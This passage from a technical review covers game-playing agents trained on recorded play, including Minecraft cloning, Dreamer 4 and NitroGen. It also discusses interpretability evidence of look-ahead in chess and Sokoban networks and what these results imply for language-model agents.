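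The labelling network could have learned from much less data. In a smaller test, policies improved as the network's training data grew to 100 hours, but barely improved beyond that. The researchers estimate that the contractor play the method needs would cost about $2,000.

### How far cloning alone got

The main policy has 0.5 billion parameters and learned by plain behavioral cloning. In 60-minute games it chopped down trees, made planks, swam and hunted animals. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables per game, compared with 5.44 for the contractors, and got no further towards diamonds. A proficient player makes a crafting table in about 50 seconds, so after training on 70,000 hours of video, the policy could unreliably complete roughly the first minute of the task.

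One likely reason is that the network isn't given a goal. It predicts what a typical player in the videos would do next, and typical players also build, explore and fight. Further training on narrower data helped a great deal, which fits this explanation. After training on videos of people starting new worlds, the network made 2.5 times as many crafting tables but showed no new skills. After training on recordings of contractors building a basic house within ten minutes, it made 213 times as many and began to make wooden and stone tools.

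The amount of general video used in pretraining still mattered. After fine-tuning on the house-building recordings, only the model pretrained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools. That model was also about seven times as large as those trained on less video, so its size may have contributed.

### Reinforcement learning in the real game

Baker and colleagues then let a 248-million-parameter version practise in the real game, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It played about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or roughly 200,000 hours. By the end, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, collected diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The rates for people with the same goal and time limit were 57%, 15% and 12%.

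The agent needed cloning before it could learn from practice. Breaking a log takes about 60 attack actions in a row, so a player who attacked at random half the time would succeed about once in 2⁶⁰ tries. A network that began practice without cloning earned almost no reward. One cloned from the general videos learned to make furnaces but not to smelt iron in them. Only the version with further training on early-game videos reached diamonds.

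Practice could also erase skills the network had learned by cloning. The general videos include people smelting iron, but an agent cannot use that skill until it has gathered ore and built a furnace. While the network was improving at chopping trees, it could lose skills it had not yet had a chance to use. The researchers therefore penalised it for moving away from the cloned policy. Without this penalty, it got no further than making crafting tables.

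### Dreamer 4: practice inside a world model

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent trained for the same task without playing the real game. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of the contractor play that OpenAI had released.

Training begins with the world model, a transformer that learns to predict the next frame, in compressed form, from the preceding frames and actions. It then learns to predict the player's actions and rewards for 20 short tasks, such as mining a log. The action predictions provide a cloned policy, and the reward predictions provide a way to score imagined play.

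Finally, the policy practises. Starting from a recorded situation, it chooses an action, the world model generates the next frame, and the reward predictor judges whether the agent has completed the task. Repeating this produces an imagined trajectory. A value network, trained by temporal-difference learning, estimates how well each situation should turn out, and the policy minimises

$$-\tfrac12\,\underset{\text{better}}{\operatorname{mean}}\,\ln\pi(a\mid s)\;+\;\tfrac12\,\underset{\text{worse}}{\operatorname{mean}}\,\ln\pi(a\mid s)\;+\;0.3\,\operatorname{mean}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{clone}}\big)$$

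The first two terms make actions more likely if the imagined result was better than the estimate and less likely if it was worse, regardless of the size of the difference. The last term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to keep the policy close to the cloned one, as OpenAI's penalty did.

When Dreamer 4 plays the real game, it is an action predictor. Its policy outputs each action directly from the recent history and does not use the world model to compare imagined futures, unlike the Atari agents that search with their models.

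Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 games of 60 minutes each. The table gives the percentage of games in which each agent obtained an item. All four agents learned from the contractor recordings. Three learned only by behavioral cloning: one from scratch, one starting from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and one starting from Dreamer 4's world model.

| Item | Cloning from scratch | Cloning, Gemma 3 | Cloning, world model | Dreamer 4 |
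|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
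| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, but it succeeded in only 7 of 1,000 games. Its success rate for the iron pickaxe is better evidence that imagined practice works, because practice raised it from 16.9% to 29.0%. Practice made no difference to the early items, which the cloned policy already obtained nearly every time. The result is a notable success for training on a model's synthetic play, which had often failed or even lowered scores in earlier work on offline learning, as with the Atari agent JOWA.

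Starting from the world model helped even more than practising in it, raising the success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6% to 16.9% before any practice. MuZero Unplugged showed a similar pattern on Atari, where learning to predict further ahead improved an agent that did not search deeply. The Minecraft comparison is less controlled, because the world model learned from all the recordings, while the network cloned from scratch learned only from stretches in which players completed one of the tasks.

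### Who planned the route to the diamond?

The researchers gave the agent its long-range plan, a fixed list of 25 steps: mine 10 logs, make 20 planks, make a crafting table, place it, and so on to the diamond. During each test, the policy only has to carry out the current step.

The policy cloned from the world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of games with this list of tasks and in 0.1% without it. Dreamer 4 also received the list, so comparing it with that policy is still fair, but neither result shows that an agent can work out the order of the steps by itself.

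The agent's value estimates could not easily have replaced the list. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step and takes 20 steps per second, so a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of an immediate one. Diamonds are usually about 20 minutes away at the start of a game, so they contribute practically nothing to the estimates then.

### Dreamer 4 against Video PreTraining

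Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 greatly outperformed OpenAI's cloned agent while using a hundredth of the data. The better of the two OpenAI agents they tested made sticks in 53% of games and never made a wooden pickaxe. Both the data figure and the choice of OpenAI agents favor Dreamer 4. The data figure includes all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI found, but OpenAI trained its policy on only the 70,000 hours left after filtering, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used. The tests covered the original policy and the version fine-tuned on early-game videos, but not the version fine-tuned on house building, which had learned to make stone tools.

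Baker and colleagues had concluded that contractor play is far more useful for training a labelling network than for cloning directly. In the same tests, Hafner and colleagues cloned it directly, without task inputs or a world model, and their agent made a wooden pickaxe in 33.8% of games. They used sharper images and newer training methods, and kept only relevant stretches of play, so the labels themselves may not explain the different result. Still, it suggests that a small amount of accurate, relevant play can be more useful than a large amount of general video.

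Practice in the real game remains much more effective where it is possible. After reinforcement learning, OpenAI's agent found diamonds in almost 20% of its ten-minute episodes, while Dreamer 4 found them in 0.7% of its hour-long episodes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier Dreamer needed no human records, and that every copy trained found diamonds within 100 million steps of its own play. However, that agent could craft items with single commands instead of dragging them around a menu.

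### A world model needs few labelled actions

Dreamer 4's world model is another way to use video without recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but hid the actions in most of them. They scored how closely its predictions matched real video, with 0% set by a model trained without actions and 100% by one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, the model scored 85% on one measure of image similarity and 100% on another.

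The world model could also apply what it had learned about actions to new surroundings. One version was given actions only for footage of Minecraft's ordinary world. It saw the Nether and the End, which have different blocks and scenery, only in unlabelled video, but reached 76% and 80% on the two measures there. Unlabelled video shows how the game looks and changes, which is most of what a world model needs to learn. However, the agent that found diamonds had the actions for all of its training data, so it is not yet known how well a policy would do with so few action labels.

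The model is also an imperfect copy of the game. People playing inside it completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or placing a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model tested. But its memory spans only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change without cause. Because of such errors, the policy could learn habits that fail in the real game, particularly in crafting, which depends on the inventory.

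### NitroGen: reading the controller on the screen

Baker and colleagues' labelling network worked for one game. In *NitroGen* (2026), Magne, Awadalla and colleagues found labels for more than 1,000 games in videos that show the player's controller in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up.

Their program finds the controller by comparing frames with about 300 templates, and a network then reads the buttons and joysticks. They trained this network on 8 million artificial examples, made by drawing controllers in random positions over game footage. On recordings with known inputs, it read 96% of button states correctly and accounted for 84% of the variation in joystick position. The researchers masked the controller in the training videos so that the policy could not learn to read the player's inputs from the screen.

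Of the 71,000 hours of gameplay collected, about 40,000 were kept. The rest contained too little action, and training on it had led the policy to do nothing too often. The final dataset is skewed towards games that people play with a controller, and more than half of it comes from action role-playing games and platformers.

The policy is a 500-million-parameter network, trained by behaviour cloning, that takes one frame and outputs the next 16 actions. The test covers 30 tasks, such as beating a boss or reaching a place, from 10 games, and most attempts last a few minutes. Without further training for any game, average completion rates ranged from 38% to 62%, depending on the style of game and the type of task. Magne and colleagues found no significant difference between games with fixed levels, which the network could partly have memorised, and games that generate new levels each time.

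Those rates don't show how the network plays an unfamiliar game. To test transfer, the researchers removed one game from the training data, pretrained on the rest, and then fine-tuned on the missing game. They did this for two games and compared the results with the same network trained only on the new game:

| New game and data | Trained only on the new game | Pretrained on other games first |
|---|---|---|
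| Roguelike, 60 hours | 48.1% | 53.0% |
| Roguelike, 120 hours | 57.8% | 65.6% |
| Roguelike, 240 hours | 76.0% | 81.0% |
| 3D role-playing game, 30 hours: combat | 48.3% | 73.3% |
| 3D role-playing game, 30 hours: navigation | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| 3D role-playing game, 30 hours: tasks unique to the game | 63.3% | 66.6% |

Pretraining helped in every row, but by very different amounts. The gain was largest for combat in the role-playing game, a kind of play common in the training videos, and smallest for tasks unique to that game. In the roguelike, doubling the recordings of the game itself helped more than pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of other games. The network seems to carry over general habits of movement and fighting, but still has to learn each game's rules from that game.

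### Copying the last key press

Some cloning agents take their own recent actions as input, along with the screen. This can make their play smoother, but it can also teach them to repeat themselves. At 20 decisions per second, a player usually keeps pressing the same keys, so a network can predict most recorded actions by copying the last one. A network that did this would play badly, because it would seldom start a new action.

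Researchers call this kind of error causal confusion. In the standard example, a driving network learns to brake when the car's brake light is on. The light predicts braking well in the records, but only because braking turns it on.

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, studied whether more data and larger networks reduce the problem. They began with a toy version of the driving task and measured

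$$c=\log p(\text{brake}\mid\text{obstacle, light off})-\log p(\text{brake}\mid\text{no obstacle, light on})$$

A network that brakes for obstacles gets a positive score, and one that copies the light gets a negative score. Deeper networks learned to respond to the obstacle faster. A purely linear network made no progress, although a linear rule could have solved the task.

For real games, Yue and colleagues trained networks with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on human play from about 40 commercial games, including DOOM, Fortnite and Minecraft. The full dataset has more than 8,300 hours. No one can list the true cause of every action in such games, so they measured how much the predictions depend on the screen:

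$$\text{score}=\sum_{b,c}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(o_{b,c},a_{b,c})\,\|\,f(\tilde o_{b,c},a_{b,c})\big)$$

Here f gives the network's action probabilities after a sequence of frames o and actions a. To make õ, the researchers replaced about half of the frames in o with frames from other scenes in the same game, leaving the actions unchanged. The sum covers 32 sequences, each checked at 10 points. A network that only copies earlier actions would produce the same probabilities in both cases and score zero.

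Scores rose with network size and with the amount of data, except in the smallest dataset. This is good evidence that larger networks rely more on the screen, but weaker evidence of causal reasoning, because the score doesn't show whether a network responds sensibly or to the right part of the screen. Scores kept rising even when networks trained for too long and their predictions on new data got worse. The measure also doesn't test whether a network can foresee the consequences of an action, which planning would require.

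### Better predictions and better play

Larger networks also played somewhat better. Human raters watched clips and counted mistakes such as walking into walls, missing targets and standing idle. Over 18 clips of DOOM and Quake, the largest network averaged about 4.3 mistakes per 100 seconds and the smallest 6.7. In a simple racing game the researchers built, the largest finished a lap in 36.8 seconds on average and the smallest in 41.1. In their shooting game, the scores were nearly equal.

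Yue and colleagues describe their best model as competitive with people in a variety of 3D games and highly competent at simple games that don't need complex planning. The tests above compare the networks with one another, so they offer little support for the comparison with people. They also count mistakes, which doesn't show whether an agent finishes a level. Because all the test games appear in the training data, the tests provide no evidence about how well the model transfers to new games.

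One test, a Quake maze, did require several steps in sequence, because the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. The networks often missed a button, but succeeded much more often when they received the written instruction "press the red button". Yue and colleagues explain that skipping a button differs only slightly from the recorded behaviour, so cloning barely penalises it, even though it makes the level impossible to finish. The same weakness would matter in Minecraft, where one missing item stops further progress.

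Prediction error falls predictably as data increase. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, found that cloning and world modelling follow the same types of power law as language modelling, though the exact numbers depend on the task and the design of the network. For their largest network, Yue and colleagues fitted

$$L(D)=L_\infty+\Big(\frac{D_c}{D}\Big)^{0.234}$$

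where D is the number of training frames and L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Doubling the data removes only about 15% of the avoidable error, and halving it takes about 19 times as much data.

Lower prediction error does not guarantee better play, however. Baker and colleagues found no consistent relationship between their policy's prediction error and what it achieved in Minecraft. Yue and colleagues' early networks did well on recorded data but played poorly, partly because the recordings were compressed and the live game was not. Even the choice between two methods of shrinking the image, whose results looked the same to a person, made a difference. The team also added DAgger-style data, in which a person took over whenever the agent got stuck. This data made up less than 1% of the total, but it means that training was not strictly offline.

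### History or a single frame

The four systems differ in how much of the past they use:

| System | Hours of play | Games | Parameters | Input for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video PreTraining | 70,000 | 1 | 0.5 billion | Current and past frames |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 | 1 | 2 billion | Up to 192 steps of frames and actions (9.6 seconds) |
| NitroGen | 40,000 | Over 1,000 | 0.5 billion | Current frame only |
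| Yue and colleagues' largest model | 8,300 | About 40 | 1.2 billion | 200 steps of frames and actions (10 seconds) |

All of these agents except NitroGen are sequence models in the sense of Decision Transformer, though none takes a target return as input. NitroGen can't copy its last action because that action isn't part of its input. But it also keeps no record of a key it picked up or an enemy that has moved off the screen.

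Magne and colleagues found that adding earlier frames did not help. They had chosen tasks in which the opening screen shows what to do, so the result may not hold for games that depend on memory. They state that NitroGen only reacts to what it sees and can't plan over long periods. The other systems' window of around ten seconds is long enough to finish a movement or a fight, but far too short to cover the 20 minutes of work needed to get a diamond.

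### Games that do not wait

Speed is one reason to keep using agents that act without deliberating. Yue and colleagues' largest network can make 40 decisions per second on a high-end home graphics card, twice as many as it needs. Magne and colleagues avoided the need for speed by freezing the game while NitroGen computed its actions.

Language models that reason before acting have more trouble. *Scaling in Games*, an October 2026 paper on continued training across virtual worlds, tested frontier models of this kind. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in those tests, scores on fast 3D tasks fell sharply when the game kept running while the models were thinking.

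Qiu and colleagues tried to combine reasoning with fast control. Their model adds actions to a queue, and the program carries them out while the model reasons about the next ones. If an answer takes L seconds, the queue must already hold at least L seconds of actions, and the answer must supply at least L more. The model therefore has to choose actions up to 2L seconds beyond the last frame it saw. With a three-second delay, that is six seconds, which is a long time in a fast game.

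The model has 2 billion parameters. It learned first from the play of a 27-billion-parameter language model, then through reinforcement learning on 395 small browser games. It averaged 30.9% progress on 170 tasks from 34 other games. On a subset of 31 tasks, it matched its teacher, with both at 21.8%. Programs that a language model wrote between attempts did better than either.

That study used demonstrations from a model instead of people, and *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) also avoids collecting new human play. Its system generates games that exercise particular skills, rejects those that are trivial or can be won without following the instructions, and records scripted players to use as demonstrations. The recordings include exact action labels, so the actions don't have to be inferred from video, but the method only works for games simple enough that a person or program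 can write a competent player.

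## Whether an action predictor plans internally

An action predictor's program has no planning step, but its network may still have learned to look ahead during training. Researchers cannot tell from scores, such as Gato's in Sokoban, whether a network does this, so they examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

The best evidence of internal look-ahead comes from a chess network and a Sokoban network, both trained differently from Decision Transformer and Gato. There is good evidence that transformers trained only on recorded moves can track the current state of a game, but hardly anyone has tested whether they look ahead.

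### What would count as evidence

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define planning without reference to how a network is built. An agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does.

Researchers usually look for such sequences with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact from a network's activations, such as the direction in which the agent will next push a certain box. If the probe succeeds, the activations probably contain that information. But the probe may have worked out the answer itself from the current position, so researchers also train probes on the raw input or on an untrained network for comparison.

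A network may also contain information that it never uses. Researchers test whether it uses the information with an intervention, changing the activations while the network runs. Suppose a probe decodes "left at the junction" from an agent's activations. If researchers edit those activations to encode "right" and the agent then turns right, the information was guiding its behaviour.

Even if researchers can decode a future move from a network's activations, the move might be only a habit. An agent that always takes the same route has a predictable future, and its activations may encode the whole route. The case for planning is stronger if the network also abandons a route that turns out to be blocked, or switches between alternatives.

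### A decision transformer in a corridor

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Bloom (2023) trained a three-layer decision transformer on a small memory task and examined how the model worked. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, beside either a ball or a key. The far end has a ball on one side and a key on the other, and the agent earns a reward for going to the object that matches the first one. The training data were 24,000 episodes from an agent that had learned by playing. In two-thirds of them, Bloom made that agent's choices much more random, so the data included many failures.

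The network walks to the end and turns towards the matching object if its target return is high, or towards the other object if the target is 0. The only real decision is the turn at the end. Bloom could override the network's moves from the keyboard, and after a turn the network nearly always walked forward, even if it had given the opposite turn a higher probability just before. A planner with a high target return would have turned back. Bloom thinks an unusual move makes the network start imitating the more random player in its data. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence about whose play it is continuing.

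The network's behaviour looks more deliberate in one of the four possible layouts, where it turns round to look at the first object again before choosing. But when given a target return of 0 in the same layout, it turns towards the wrong object 88% of the time, so it apparently already had the information it needed to choose. Bloom did not find an explanation.

Bloom also swapped the first object and traced the effect through the network. The information passed directly from the one observation that showed the object to the latest observation, where the network predicts its action. This is evidence of memory but not of planning, which the task is too simple to require. Bloom did not probe for future moves. A follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, studies how the same network encodes its observations.

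There are few other studies of this kind. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studied a transformer trained by supervised learning on a variety of planning tasks. The transformer tended to rely on intermediate results stored at earlier positions in the sequence, so it did part of the computation for choosing an action before the decision. It used neither a standard model-free method, such as value learning, nor standard planning with a model. More recent work, such as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), has looked for plans in language-model agents. There seems to be no comparable analysis of Multi-Game Decision Transformer or Gato.

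### Othello-GPT and the present board

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a list of moves does not directly show who owns each square. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

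After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings.

Probes could read the board from the network's activations. The best one misjudged 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations so that one disc appeared to have the other colour, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the edit. The edits also worked for boards that could never occur in a real game.

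Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear one works if it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network records discs this way rather than as black or white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the mechanism as two steps, in which the network updates its record of the board and then uses that record to predict legal moves.

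Researchers often call this record a world model, but Zidan and colleagues note that the term has no agreed definition. Othello-GPT computes how each move changed the board, which is part of what a planning agent needs from its world model. But the experiments show this only for moves already in the list, not for moves it might make next. Looking further ahead also would not have helped the network trained on random games predict moves, because random players follow no strategy.

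Li and colleagues trained another version on about 110,000 championship games, so it is a behaviour-cloning agent much like the others trained on human play. Its predictions depended on many squares that did not affect whether a move was legal, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy. Li and colleagues did not test whether it anticipated later moves.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

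Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network with the search switched off. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Its training was close to offline training, because it used supervised learning on searches an earlier version had run. But its targets were the results of a search in each position, whereas Decision Transformer and Gato learned only from the actions players took.

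In one test puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

The researchers tested this on 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position, ran the network on both, and copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original. Copying the square of the player's follow-up move, h4 in the example, greatly reduced the network's preference for the right first move. In one layer, the average effect was equivalent to a fall in that move's probability from 50% to 13%. Most other squares mattered much less.

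They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the follow-up move back to the square of the first move, through one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that weight to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe identified the square of the follow-up move 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

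Together, the probe and the interventions are strong evidence that the network uses a future move to choose the present one. They do not show how often it does so in ordinary games, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles likely to require looking ahead. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply was not a capture on the square of the first move. The researchers followed only the best line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives.

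Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, searched further ahead and found traces of the player's third and fourth moves in a line (the fifth and seventh when both sides' moves are counted). The probe for the fourth move did only slightly better on the trained network than on an untrained one, so this seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The depth also varied greatly with the type of position. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it considers more than one.

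### Right answers that the network discards

A network can find a move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the same chess network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The earlier tests for look-ahead gave similar results in these puzzles, so the look-ahead had not failed.

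The cause seems to be that the last layers favor safe moves. In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution included a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A network's move, good or bad, therefore doesn't prove whether it looked ahead.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

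Bush and colleagues studied a network that learned Sokoban by online reinforcement learning, from 250 million steps of its own play rather than from game records. The network is not a transformer. It runs three rounds of computation on the board before every move and keeps a separate list of numbers for each square. This design suits route-finding on a grid much better than a standard transformer does.

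For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They did far better when given the network's activations than when given the picture of the board. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The routes also changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating them. It extended them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one that worked. When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate. The plans appeared during training at about the same time as the agent's ability to solve more puzzles after such a pause.

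For the intervention, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. They steered the agent towards the longer route by adding the probe's own weights to the activations at selected squares:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

Here g is the list of numbers for the square at (x, y), and w_k is the probe's direction for instruction k, such as "down" or "never". The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the longer route, and how often it did so when random numbers of similar size were added instead.

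| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random | Box's path, probe weights | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits changed the agent's route through the level, not just its next move. This is the clearest evidence that a network without a programmed planning step can learn to plan. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker because it comes mainly from examples.

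*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. Parts of the network's memory hold moves more than ten steps ahead. The connections between these parts encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a world model. When a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can replace it. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but strengthening the connections between these parts by 40% let it solve a level on a 40-by-40 board.

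The chess result shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead through supervised training, at least when its targets come from a search. Neither network shows whether one can learn this by copying moves alone.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, in the sense that someone could calculate the model from the agent's choices.

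The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which every state is reachable from every other and the rules stay the same. The agent takes a goal as input and always makes the same choice in the same situation. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the door, then open it", or a choice between several sequences. For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the estimate P̂ calculated from the agent's choices then satisfies

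$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with 50% probability and an agent that succeeds 90% as often as the best agent, the error is at most about 0.11 with 51 subgoals and 0.05 with 201.

The proof shows how to estimate a probability from the agent's choices. Suppose a stuck door opens on 70% of attempts, and the agent will try it ten times. It must first choose between two goals, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. When r is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice and succeeds 65% of the time. When r is 7, "at most 7" is better and succeeds 62% of the time. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" as r goes from 6 to 7, and an observer can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. More attempts make the estimate more precise. The formula includes δ because an imperfect agent may switch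 slightly too early or too late.

The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. To open a door on the next move, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing definite about these probabilities from such an agent's play, even if it plays perfectly.

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent plans with it. A huge table that listed the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, although looking up an action involves no prediction. In practice, a network could hardly memorise so many goals separately, but that argument is not part of the proof.

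The standard of competence is also very high, since real agents fail completely at some goals. However, the proof needs only a small subset of the goals, and the researchers also tested agents that fall short of that standard, training them on random play in an environment with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model was low, and it shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

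Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the other assumptions. The extended theorem covers agents that see only part of their environment and, if δ is below one half, agents that choose at random. It also works with simpler goals. In the door example, the goal "at most 7 openings in 10 attempts" covers 968 different orders of success and failure, while one of Cifuentes's versions uses goals that combine only two sequences.

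### Whether Decision Transformer or Gato qualifies

Decision Transformer does not meet the conditions, because the only goal a user can give it is a number of points. Even if a game awarded one point per opening, the user could request 7 points but could not offer it a choice between "at most 7" and "more than 7". It also scores near 0 on the medium-sized AntMaze tasks, which shows that it lacks the required competence.

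Gato comes closer, because a user can specify its task with a demonstration or a written instruction. But its 604 tasks are spread across many environments, and the theorem requires a wide range of goals within one. BabyAI and Meta-World are the best candidates for such an environment. Gato did well on both, but it was trained on those tasks. Reed and colleagues found no clear benefit from demonstrations in new environments, so there is no evidence that Gato could pursue an arbitrary sequence of subgoals.

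The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that either system contains a world model, or to rule one out, because an agent can have an accurate model and still act badly. Probes and interventions could provide more direct evidence. For example, researchers could repeat the Sokoban experiments on a transformer trained only to imitate recorded games, and check whether it too represents pushes it has not yet made.

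## What these results say about language-model agents

Networks such as Gato act competently in games although their programs contain no planning step. Language models learn in much the same way, by predicting the next token in text people wrote. This suggests that the lack of a planner should not stop a language model from being a capable agent.

The conclusion is correct, but the argument supports it only weakly. The capable language-model agents of 2026 also learn by reinforcement learning, reason in writing before they act, and write programs, so they are poor examples of acting without a planner.

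The argument's first step holds for some games and fails for others. Cloning reached human level in most Atari games, and Metamon's action predictors reached roughly the top 10% of Pokémon accounts. In Minecraft, none of the agents that only cloned recordings found a diamond. The step also assumes that a network doesn't plan if its program has no planner. The chess and Sokoban networks learned to look ahead without being programmed to, so a strong action predictor may also be planning.

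The second step describes pretraining well. Reed and colleagues compare Gato's network to a large language model, and both learn by predicting tokens. But most of Gato's training records came from agents that had already mastered each task by trial and error, whereas few of the web pages used to train a language model contain a complete solution to what a user will later ask for.

One competent agent without a planner is enough to show that an agent doesn't always need one. But it is weak evidence that an agent can do without one on tasks that require foresight, where the game agents did worst.

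### Reactions to Gato, four years later

On 14 May 2022, days after DeepMind presented Gato, co-author Nando de Freitas wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the full thread, which The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reprints, he wanted bigger models, but also safer, faster and more efficient ones, with better memory, more kinds of input, new kinds of data, and both online and offline learning. Solving these problems, he wrote, would deliver artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable and versatile as a person. In MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind’s new AI model misses what’s actually cool*, two other co-authors, Jackie Kay and Scott Reed, declined to make such a prediction when asked.

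Much of what de Freitas expected has happened. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, point out that a single model now writes code, solves mathematics problems and operates a computer from screenshots. They attribute progress in computer use to training in precise pointing, automatically generated environments for reinforcement learning, and faster responses. De Freitas's list covers most of these, but calling them "scale" is misleading, because training a larger Gato on the same records would not have given it those environments or any practice in them.

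Others saw Gato as many narrow skills in one network. A writer at The Next Web compared it to a console that stores 600 games, and thought AGI was decades or even centuries away. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, agreed with Murray Shanahan of DeepMind, who saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation.

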